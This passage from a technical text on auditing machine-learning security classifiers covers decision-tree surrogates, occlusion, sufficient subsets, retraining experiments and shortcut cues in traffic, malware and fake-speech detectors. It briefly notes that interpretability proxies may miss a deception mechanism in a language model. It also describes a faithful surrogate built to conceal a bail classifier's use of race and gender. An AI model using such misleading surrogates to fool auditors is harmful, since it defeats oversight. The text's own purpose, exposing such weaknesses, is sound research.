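The tree first checked whether byte 49 was 17 or less. In VPN sessions without an Ethernet header it always was, because the byte held the protocol number, which was 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In ordinary sessions, the byte depended on the manufacturer and serial number of a network card and was usually higher. Two of the machines that produced ordinary traffic had a value below 17, so the tree used byte 43 to separate their sessions from the VPN ones. Where byte 49 was above 17, the tree used byte 47 to pick out a few remaining VPN sessions.

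None of this is related to encryption or tunnels. The tree revealed a serious artifact in the dataset, but it did not yet show that the network relied on those three bytes.

### Redundant shortcuts

Jacobs and colleagues tested the tree by changing bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN sessions to values from randomly chosen ordinary sessions. If the network had followed the tree's rule, it would have misclassified every VPN session. They then altered longer stretches of the input. These are the network's average scores:

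| Bytes changed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, so the network must have had other cues. In a 2023 presentation, Jacobs and colleagues pointed out one of them, byte 23, which is part of the file's metadata and records the link type. It was 1 for recordings with Ethernet headers and 101 for those without, so it alone separated most of the VPN sessions from the ordinary ones. The missing header also shifted every later field by 14 bytes, so the classes differed at many more positions.

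The scores on the unaltered sessions also fit this explanation. Roughly a tenth of the VPN sessions had Ethernet headers, and a network that misclassified only those sessions would get about the same averages. Jacobs and colleagues do not report which sessions the network got wrong, so this remains a guess.

When Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes, the network did little better than random guessing, although the other 84% of its input was intact. This supports the conclusion that the network depended on the start of the file, but it does not show how much each cue contributed, because those 128 bytes can also include the beginning of a packet's contents. They also did not retrain the network, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the altered input was unlike the training data.

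### Why a perfect copy can use different inputs

In the original test sessions, the link type, the protocol number and the shifted fields nearly always indicated the same verdict. A tree that used any one of them could therefore reproduce the verdicts of a network that used all of them. When cues agree throughout the data used to measure fidelity, the measurement cannot be used to tell which of them the network relies on.

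Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead its users, because correlated features let the surrogate use entirely different inputs from the model. To show how someone could exploit this, they built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated a surrogate that copied it closely without mentioning either. In a study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this surrogate instead of the classifier's real rules. A security vendor could likewise supply a faithful tree that leaves out IP addresses, even if its detector relies on them. An auditor should extract the tree independently and then test it.

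A surrogate may also stop matching the model when the data changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the transformers' internal representations. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as its original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Another simplified version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. These simplified models were not decision trees, but any surrogate can have the same problem. Someone who wants to use a surrogate to predict a detector's behaviour on a new network needs to measure its fidelity on traffic from that network.

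Sometimes the tree identifies what the model uses. Trustee's tree for Kitsune relied mainly on how many packets each device had sent over the last minute or the last 1.5 seconds. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by spacing out some of the packets in the simulated Mirai attack to keep traffic within chosen limits, such as 10 to 50 packets per second. Kitsune's anomaly scores then fell into the range of harmless traffic. The pruned tree copied Kitsune less exactly than the VPN detector's tree copied its model, but the tree's main cue did affect Kitsune's scores.

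### nPrintML and the attackers' machines

nPrintML, the intrusion detector that failed on traffic from a university campus, reads the first five packets of a flow as 4,480 separate features. Each feature is one bit of a packet header and has the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the bit is absent. Trustee's tree copied its verdicts on CIC-IDS-2017 with a fidelity of 0.999.

The questions at the top of the tree concerned the time-to-live field. This is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets do not circulate forever. Linux normally starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. In CIC-IDS-2017, the harmless traffic came from machines inside the monitored network and the attacks came from machines outside it. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, and the denial-of-service flood came from a Windows machine. If packets from inside crossed no router before the recording and packets from outside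 crossed one, these are the values:

| Sender | Time to live | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, inside | 64 | 01000000 |
| Windows, inside | 128 | 10000000 |
| Linux, outside | 63 | 00111111 |
| Windows, outside | 127 | 01111111 |

The third bit from the left is 1 only for the outside machines, and among those, the second bit is 1 only for Windows. The tree used these two bits, which are enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic, and the flood from the other attacks, by the sender's location and operating system alone.

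Jacobs and colleagues then removed the time-to-live bits from the dataset, retrained nPrintML, and examined the new tree. They kept removing the most prominent features in this way until the only bits left were those for TCP options, which are settings that two machines exchange when they open a connection. The F1 score fell only from 0.999 to 0.990. Operating systems choose different TCP options, so these bits may also have identified the attackers' machines.

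This experiment shows that the dataset contained many sufficient shortcuts, but not how many of them the original detector used, because retraining let nPrintML find new cues each time. In the VPN case, by contrast, a single trained network kept working after some of its cues were gone, so it must have learned several at once.

For the campus test, Jacobs and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of harmless flows, denial-of-service attempts and port scans from about 12 hours of traffic. The average F1 score was 0.282. The average recall was 0.315, slightly worse than the 0.333 that a detector would get by calling every flow harmless.

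The tree helps explain why nPrintML recognised only one port scan in seven. One branch identified a scan by the absence of a second packet, because most scans in the training data had only one. On the campus network, most scans included a second packet, which attackers send to avoid triggering a defence against floods of connection requests.

### What a clean tree does not prove

According to Jacobs and colleagues, a single confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but failing to find one does not prove the model trustworthy. A shortcut can be missed because the tree reproduced the model's decisions using a legitimate feature that happened to agree with the shortcut, or because pruning removed the relevant branch. Trustee also relies on an expert to judge the tree's rules, and the expert may see nothing wrong with a suspicious one. A tree that needs only two or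 three features often indicates a shortcut, but it can also mean that the task is easy enough not to need a neural network.

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same limit when they replace part of a model with a more readable proxy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the proxy can conclude only that they did not find one there. The original model may produce the same outputs in another way.

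### Later uses and criticisms

Researchers now commonly use Trustee to examine network classifiers. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) applied it alongside SHAP to recent detectors and proposed criteria for how well explanations of whole models and of single predictions agree. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee on four different models and got trees with the same top questions, which suggests the cue came from the dataset rather than one model's design.

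In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, summarised the results for nine models, including the pretrained traffic classifiers ET-BERT and YaTC, from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. Their reported F1 scores were all close to 1, but the team judged that none of the models could be trusted outside the data it was trained on. They traced the problem in every case to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. The team, which includes Trustee's creators, chose the papers through an informal survey and could examine only work they could reproduce, so the results do not show how many published models fail.

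The ISCXVPN dataset remains widely used, and researchers are still finding artifacts in it. In September 2026, *Beyond Measurement Metrics* examined how many of the dataset's flow identifiers occur in only one application, since a model can infer the label from such an identifier alone.

Some of the criticism concerns fidelity. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried Trustee on an autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic. The tree agreed with this detector on only 47–60% of flows, depending on the dataset. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single tree is too coarse to follow the detector's boundary. Giving Trustee only harmless flows probably also contributed, because these would include few examples of what the detector flags. For Kitsune, which also uses autoencoders, Jacobs and colleagues gave Trustee equal numbers of harmless and attack packets and got a fidelity of 0.99,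 although on a different measure. High fidelity is still possible with only harmless flows, since another method, SCD-Tree, reached 93–95% under the same conditions in Fu and colleagues' tests.

Wang and colleagues object that this kind of diagnosis applies to only one classifier and depends on the interpretation method, so their BiasSeeker examines only the data. But an auditor judging a finished detector still needs to know which cues it uses.

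To improve on trees built from raw features, *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's decisions through higher-level concepts. It reports 93–99% fidelity on video streaming, congestion control and detecting denial-of-service attacks. High fidelity does not solve the problem of redundant cues, as the VPN case shows.

IDSForge, by Fu and colleagues, uses no surrogate. It learns the normal range of each feature for traffic to each server and turns these ranges into rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. A flow that matches no rule raises an alert. The rules are the detector, so their fidelity is 100% by definition. The F1 score was at least 98.79% on all six datasets. Anyone reading the rules can see exactly what the detector checks, but a readable rule can still be a shortcut. One of the six datasets was CIC-IDS-2017, on which nPrintML had scored almost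 perfectly from the bits of a single header field.

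## Altering inputs to test what a model relies on

Heatmaps and decision trees suggest which parts of an input matter to a model. To test this, an auditor has to change those parts and run the model again. How to interpret the result depends on what the auditor changes and whether they retrain the model afterwards.

| Question | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Is the region sufficient for this prediction? | Keep only the region and hide everything else |
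| Is the region necessary to this model? | Hide the region in the test inputs |
| Is the region necessary to any model trained on this data? | Hide the region in the training and test inputs, then train again |

A feature can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. In the example from the section on attribution, a file had traces of both packing and malicious behaviour, and either feature alone gave it the maximum malware score of 1. Removing just one of them would therefore leave the score unchanged.

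If a model retrained without a region of the input still performs well, that region was not necessary. Poor performance is weaker evidence that the region was necessary, because another architecture or training method might still have succeeded without it.

### Hiding one part at a time

Occlusion hides one part of an input at a time and measures how far the score falls. The effect of part i is

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

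For the example file, both effects are zero because either feature alone keeps the score at 1. Hiding both lowers it to 0. Redundancy also explains why the VPN detector kept working after Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in its decision tree.

Side-channel attacks, which recover secret keys from measurements such as a chip's power use, have the same problem. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) notes that when many measurements leak the same secret, hiding one has little effect. With T measurements there are 2ᵀ combinations to hide, too many to try, so the paper's method learns which measurements to hide. It trains this choice to worsen the classifier's predictions as much as possible, while training the classifier to predict the secret as well as possible from the remaining measurements.

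### Finding a subset that is enough

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that is enough, with everything else hidden, for the model to reach the same decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced the idea along with a way to find such subsets using only the model's outputs:

1. Choose a confidence threshold τ, such as 0.99, and a value to put in place of hidden features, such as the average over the dataset.
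2. Try hiding each remaining feature in turn. Permanently hide the one whose loss lowers the model's confidence least.
3. Repeat step 2 until every feature is hidden, and record the order.
4. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the sufficient subset.
5. Hide that subset and repeat steps 2–4 to look for another. Stop when the remaining features can no longer reach τ.

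*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which concerns models of program code, states the conditions formally. The subsets S₁ to S_N must not overlap, and

- f(x_S) ≥ τ for each subset S,
- no smaller part of any S also reaches τ, and
- f(x_R) < τ for the features R that belong to no subset.

For the example file, the first choice in step 2 is a tie, because hiding either feature leaves the score at 1. If the program hides packing first, the first subset it finds is behaviour and the second is packing. An auditor who stopped after one subset would miss the other.

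### Confident answers from a few pixels

The same four researchers then applied the method to image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). They say that a classifier overinterprets its input when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people.

They first used CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures with 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Three kinds of network needed, on average, only 2.2–2.5% of a picture to be at least 99% confident in their original answer. That is about 25 of 1,024 pixels. The researchers then kept the last 5% of pixels that the procedure would have hidden in each picture, and compared them with a random 5%. These are the accuracies:

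| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Complete | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced pictures at each of three sizes. They classified 19.2% correctly when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown 50%. People classify about 94% of the complete pictures correctly.

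ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. The original procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network for a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, so Carter and colleagues ranked the pixels by gradient and hid 100 at a time, which takes about 900 steps. The resulting subsets are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Inception v3 needed 9.1% of a picture on average to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

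Inception v3 classified 77.2% of full ImageNet images correctly, and 73.9% when given only a selected 10% of the pixels in each image. A new network trained on such subsets reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that carry over to the test set, so a high test score cannot rule out overinterpretation.

### Objections to the pixel experiments

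A subset of an input can be sufficient for a prediction without explaining why the network originally made it. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports that, for any randomly chosen label, it was possible to find a subset of a picture that made the network more than 90% confident in that label. If one subset of a ship picture makes the network confident that it shows a dog, finding another that makes it confident of a ship is weak evidence of why it originally classified the picture as a ship. The paper compares such subsets to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to produce a chosen answer. Carter and colleagues point out that their own subsets leave the visible pixels unchanged, but choosing which pixels to hide also alters the picture.

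The subsets were also specific to one network. One copy of ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but accuracy on the same subsets fell to 25.8% for another copy trained from a different random start. Carter and colleagues attribute this drop to underspecification, since each copy may use different patterns. The drop also fits the objection that the search finds patterns that happen to work on one network.

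Training on the subsets has another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and an explanation method hides the object. A new network can then get the answer from the position of the hole. If C is the class, M the mask that marks the hidden pixels and x′ the masked picture, the information about the class divides up as

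I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask itself. If every hidden pixel has a recognisable value, a network can read the mask from the picture. The last term is then zero, so nothing offsets the information in the mask. In one of Rong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier that saw only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete pictures.

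Carter and colleagues' masks seem to have leaked information too. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on complete pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen from each picture. A network is unlikely to learn more from 5% of a picture than from all of it. The choice of pixels probably revealed some of ResNet18's answers, since ResNet18 itself scored about 95%.

Random subsets avoid this problem because their masks are unrelated to the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached 50–54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Inception v3 reached 64.5% on ImageNet with a random 10%. Pictures are highly redundant, but the higher scores on chosen subsets probably depend a lot on how the pixels were chosen. The random subsets may also be meaningful to people, since a random tenth of an ImageNet picture has almost nine times as many pixels as an entire CIFAR-10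 picture, and the human test did not include ImageNet.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2022) shows that even without retraining, the shape of a mask can also distort estimates of how much a model relies on relevant features, and that training on more varied images is not enough to prevent this. The paper proposes applying the mask inside the network's layers as well as to the input, so that the network processes only the visible part.

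The sufficiency test is still useful to an auditor. If a malware detector stays 99% confident when given only the unused space between file sections, it can raise an alarm without any code as input. The test does not show that the detector ignores the code in complete files. Some researchers now ask for more than sufficiency. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a "complete" explanation as one that is both sufficient and necessary, with nothing superfluous. For the example file, only packing and behaviour together form a complete explanation.

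### Removing unused code from programs

To test necessity, Arp and colleagues studied classifiers that identify a program's author from its style. They used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest, written by 204 people who had each solved the same eight problems. A classifier therefore could not tell the authors apart by the problems they solved. But the contest rewards speed, and most contestants copied a personal template into their files, including code that the problem did not need. This unused code identifies a contestant well but is much less likely to appear in ordinary programs.

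Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code, then ran two published attribution methods under three conditions:

| Unused code | Accuracy compared with the original files |
|---|---|
| Left in all files | No change |
| Deleted from the test files only | 48% lower for both methods |
| Deleted from training and test files, with retraining | 6% lower for one method and 7% for the other |

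Arp and colleagues conclude that both classifiers had relied heavily on the templates. They find the last row encouraging, because the retrained classifiers could identify most authors from other features. Some of those features may still come from templates, since the tool deletes only code that a program does not use. The remaining 6–7% loss could mean that the templates held information found nowhere else, or that shorter files contain less evidence of style.

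The 48% is harder to interpret because the classifiers had never seen files without unused code, and that unfamiliarity may explain part of the loss. Deleting a similar amount of other code would show how much of the loss comes from the deletion itself.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The pixel experiments show how large this effect can be. Networks trained on complete pictures did no better than chance on a random 5% of the pixels, even though those pixels contained enough information for networks trained on such subsets to reach at least 50% accuracy. Networks trained on random 5% subsets also did poorly on complete pictures, scoring only 26–39%, although complete pictures contain every pixel in the subsets.

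Matched retraining avoids this problem by making the same change to the training and test inputs and then retraining the model. According to Rong and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to test attribution methods and called it Remove and Retrain.

Yu and colleagues compared test-only changes with matched retraining on encrypted traffic. They either replaced all IP addresses with zeros or remapped them separately for each flow, so that an address no longer identified the same machine in different flows. The losses are related by simple subtraction:

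test-only loss = loss recovered by retraining + remaining loss

YaTC and NetMamba classified flows from USTC-TFC, and ET-BERT classified single packets from another dataset, CSTNET. These are the Macro-F1 scores:

| Model and change | Original | Changed at test time only | Matched retraining | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, zeros | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% | −0.1 |
| YaTC, remapped | 99.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% | 0.0 |
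| NetMamba, zeros | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.0 |
| NetMamba, remapped | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.2% | 0.2 |
| ET-BERT, zeros | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% | 47.1 |
| ET-BERT, remapped | 82.4% | 5.4% | 33.0% | 49.4 |

Retraining recovered nearly everything that YaTC and NetMamba had lost. ET-BERT lost 78.1 points when zeros replaced the addresses, and retraining recovered only 31.0 of them. Yu and colleagues suggest that the addresses may have held information that ET-BERT could not find elsewhere, or that the zeros may have been incompatible with what it learned in pretraining. Training ET-BERT from random weights, with and without the addresses, would help separate these explanations because it would remove any effect of pretraining.

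Removing a single field and retraining has the same weakness as occlusion. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, on ISCXVPN, a classifier given only the destination port scored 48 points higher when packets from one connection could be in both the training and test sets. The port was therefore a strong cue under that split. But removing it from the full set of fields and retraining lowered the score by only 0.1 points, presumably because other fields could replace it.

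### Reliance or unfamiliarity?

YaTC, NetMamba and the authorship classifiers all score clearly lower when tested on altered inputs, and retraining on such inputs mostly or entirely reverses the drop. Arp and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on the part they removed, while Yu and colleagues attribute it largely to the mismatch between training and test inputs. The scores alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, because the original YaTC may have relied on the addresses and the retrained one may have switched to other cues, such as the ports, much as nPrintML did when Jacobs and colleagues retrained it.

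An auditor can test whether a model relies on a suspect field by swapping the field's value instead of hiding it. The auditor first substitutes the value from another example of the same class, then the value from an example of a different class. Both swaps use values like those in the training data, and both can make the field inconsistent with the rest of the input. If only the swap between classes changes many verdicts, the model relies on the field.

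Comparing two models can also help. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared two fake-speech detectors with the same architecture. Both learned from the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, in which silence is a known cue. One was trained on recordings with added noise, and the other with a wider range of changes, including trimming the parts without speech. The researchers then added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake test recordings and measured the detection cost, a weighted combination of the two kinds of error.

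The cost rose to about 65 times its original value for the detector trained only with added noise, and by 49% for the other. In a separate test, telephone compression, which is unrelated to the suspected cue, raised the two detectors' costs by similar amounts, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues argue that adding silence cannot remove any traces of speech synthesis, so the first detector must have relied on silence.

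The contrast supports that conclusion, but the ratio exaggerates the difference. The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, while the second's rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The second detector was less sensitive to silence but no better at recognising the altered fakes. The added silence was much longer than any in the training recordings, so its unfamiliarity may have contributed to the increases.

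### Altering training and test data separately

An experimenter can also plant a cue and see whether a model learns it. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, altered genuine and fake speech separately in the training and test data. They used the ASVspoof 2019 recordings and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts as large a share of fakes as it rejects of genuine recordings. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate near 100% means that nearly every verdict is wrong. The table gives the results for AASIST, a neural network that works on the raw sound wave:

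| Altered recordings | Noise | MP3 compression | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training and test recordings | 4.05% | 3.12% | 2.98% |
| All training recordings | 3.50% | 2.31% | 2.31% |
| All test recordings | 14.71% | 3.71% | 2.31% |
| Genuine test recordings | 13.27% | 3.96% | 2.38% |
| Fake test recordings | 1.06% | 1.62% | 1.52% |
| Genuine recordings in training and test | 0.22% | 0.88% | 2.20% |
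| Fake recordings in training and test | 0.01% | 0.52% | 1.32% |
| Genuine in training, fake in test | 99.82% | 35.96% | 7.79% |
| Fake in training, genuine in test | 99.95% | 36.03% | 9.88% |

Adding noise to all the test recordings gave an error rate of 14.71%, mostly because the detector classified noisy genuine recordings as fake. Retraining the detector with matching noise reduced the error rate to 4.05%.

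When only one class was noisy, and it was the same class in training and testing, the detector's error rate was 0.22% or less. When the noise moved to the other class for testing, the detector misclassified nearly every sample. It had learned to classify by the noise, even though the speech still contained the evidence it would otherwise have used. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this because its noise would have been in the same class as in training.

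Sahidullah and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the detectors' scores to measure the strength of each cue. In the model, the average genuine recording scores d + 2β above the average fake when the altered class stays the same, and d − 2β above it when the altered class switches. The term d measures how well the detector separates the classes, and β measures the effect of the planted cue. For AASIST and noise, d was 0.501 and β was 0.598, which gives differences of 1.70 and −0.70. The negative value corresponds to the reversed verdicts. For loudness, β was only 0.008, so switching classes barely changed the difference. The fit is approximate. For MP3 compression, it gives a difference of −0.14 after the switch, but the error rate was 36%, so genuine recordings still tended to score higher.

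A cue that one model learns may not affect another. After μ-law encoding, a form of compression used in telephony, AASIST's error rate stayed between 1.6% and 2.3% in every condition, while an older statistical detector had error rates of 79% and 82% when the encoded class switched. Experiments with planted cues show what a model can learn from a cue that separates the classes, but not whether the original data contains such a cue or whether a detector trained on that data uses it.

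### What each pattern supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its answer when only the region is visible | The region is sufficient for this model on this input | Whether the model used the region when it saw the complete input |
| A new model trained on only the region does well | The region predicts the label in this dataset | Whether the mask's shape helped, and whether the audited model uses the region |
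| Hiding the region at test time has no effect | This model can do without the region | Whether the model uses the region when it is visible |
| Hiding the region at test time causes a large loss, and matched retraining recovers it | Other information in the data can replace the region | Whether the original model relied on the region or failed because the input was unfamiliar |
| Hiding the region at test time causes a large loss, and most of it remains after matched retraining | The region probably holds information that the rest of the input lacks | Whether pretraining or the training settings caused the loss |
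| Hiding the region at test time has no effect, but retraining without it causes a loss | The retraining went wrong, since the original model did well without the region | What went wrong |
| Swapping the region between classes changes verdicts, but swapping it within a class does not | The model relies on the region | Whether the region is relevant to the task |
| Moving a planted cue to the other class reverses the verdicts | This kind of model can learn the cue | Whether the original data contains the cue |

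## Deciding whether a cue is a shortcut or real evidence

Swapping a field between classes can show that a detector relies on the field, but not whether it should. On one view, any cue without a meaningful link to the threat is a shortcut, even if it predicts well. Mohammed and Zhang take this approach when they label each important feature as behaviour or an artifact. On the other view, a cue that predicts well in use is evidence, whether or not people find it meaningful.

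### Predictive features that people cannot see

The second view comes mainly from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers make these errors because they use real patterns in the data that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the classifier.

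Their definitions treat a feature f as a function that gives each input x a number, with an average of zero. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an adversary is allowed to make:

E[min_δ y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in unmodified inputs, but an adversary can remove or reverse that correlation by changing the input. For images, the allowed changes are usually those too small to see. For malware, a natural choice is to allow any change that leaves the program working, which makes many more features non-robust.

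To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10 pictures that looked wrongly labelled:

1. They chose a target class for each picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the picture slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as the target.
3. They replaced the picture's label with the target.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

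With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong target. A network that learned the visible shapes would then label ordinary dogs as cats, but accuracy was 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the invisible changes.

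Several researchers replied in an online discussion that year. Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that some visible information could have leaked into the randomly relabelled set, and Ilyas and colleagues answered that the stricter version controls for this. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong. It also generalised to the original test set, so Wallace described Ilyas and colleagues' result as a special case of learning from errors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier but reflect nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both this kind and the kind that reflects patterns in the data can exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes between them.

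Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful the invisible features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set using four methods, three of which used no labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. For CIFAR-10, every method with robust features reached at least 79.1% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary pictures. With non-robust features, the lowest share was 30.7%. They call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of learning. But most security classifiers learn from labels, and non-robust features worked well for the one method that used labels, so this result does not show that the features would fail in use.

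A more serious gap is that Ilyas and colleagues took their test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so the experiment shows only that the invisible patterns hold throughout that collection. The marks that identified a hospital in the pneumonia X-rays would have passed the same test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are closely linked to recognisable patterns from others that are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, raises the question of whether people would rely on such features if they could recognise them, and calls for a theory of artifacts.

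The second view is right in principle if a shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change, because a meaningless cue that keeps working is then not a shortcut. But nobody can test a detector on next year's files. A cue's meaning still matters to an auditor because knowing why the cue predicts the label is one of the few reasons to expect that it will keep predicting it.

Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the detector is for, so Arp and colleagues recommend defining the objective in advance and checking the learned correlations against it. For example, a trace left by the compiler may help an analyst link a new file to an earlier one by the same author, even if it is poor evidence that either file is harmful.

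### How much packing reveals

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, examined files that a security company had analysed for customers over three years. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, as were up to 50% of the harmless ones. On those figures, packing is weak evidence that a file is malicious. If 1% of all files are malicious, a packed file has only a 1.5% chance of being malicious. An earlier study of web downloads, which they cite, found packing in 58% of malicious and 54% of harmless files, which would make the chance 1.07%.

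A classifier can give packing far more weight than this if its training data contains few packed harmless files. Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs, the same files that Mohammed and Zhang later used. They also made packed copies with nine existing packers and with one of their own, which encrypts the entire program. They then trained random forests on different selections:

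| Training files | Test files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Packed harmless | 23.4% false alarms, compared with 2.6% for unpacked harmless files |
| Harmless files from four packers, malicious files from the other five | The same packers with the classes swapped | 0.01–12.6% accuracy |
| Eight packers, both classes | The ninth packer | 5–83% false alarms, depending on the packer |
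| Nine packers, both classes | Packed files as originally collected | About 42% of malware missed |
| The encrypting packer, both classes | The same packer | 72.7% accuracy |

In the second row, the classifier had learned to associate certain packers with malware, and it got almost everything wrong when the packers were swapped between malicious and benign files. Training on malicious and benign files from the same packers prevents that. When the researchers trained and tested on a single ordinary packer, the F1 scores were between 0.92 and 0.97, so packing had left useful information in the files.

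That information often had little to do with behaviour. For most packers, the most important header field was the size of the program's initialised data, which was larger in malicious files than in harmless ones after packing with Themida but smaller after packing with Petite. With the encrypting packer, the classifier relied on file size and overall randomness, because the harmless programs happened to be larger. Accuracy fell to 50% when those two features were removed and the others were selected again on balanced data.

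Commercial detectors had the same problem. In February 2019, the team submitted packed files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Six of the products used machine learning on static features. Depending on the product and the packer, these six flagged 67–92% of the harmless files from the nine existing packers. The shares of harmless and malicious files they flagged always differed by less than two percentage points, so their verdicts on these files carried almost no information about harm. Researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, so packing can also influence which files they label malicious. A detector that learns to recognise packing then scores higher on test sets with those labels.

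### Changing the mix of packed files

Mohammed and Zhang tested whether a better mix of files would make a classifier use behaviour instead. They built six training sets of about 8,800 files. Half the files in each set were malicious, and all the malicious files were packed. The share of harmless files that were packed rose in steps across the sets, from none to all. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on each set and extracted a decision tree each time.

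When none of the harmless files were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text string QQSV. Four common machine instructions appear as these letters when software reads them as text, and Mohammed and Zhang identify the string as a trace of the compiler. It occurred in 69% of the harmless files and, in the first run, 8% of the malicious ones, where packing had mostly hidden it.

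Balancing the data for packing removed packing as a cue but promoted another, byte sequences from digital certificates. These became the leading features once a fifth of the harmless files were packed, and they remained among the top features even when every file was packed. In one run on the third mix, one such sequence occurred in 63% of harmless files and 4% of malicious ones.

Certificates are more plausibly evidence than compiler traces, because developers sign software to show who published it. But these classifiers only detect the certificate's bytes and do not check that the signature is valid. Mangle, one of the tools in the Delft experiments described below, copies certificates from legitimate programs. Even a valid signature does not guarantee that a program is benign, since Stuxnet and other malware have had one.

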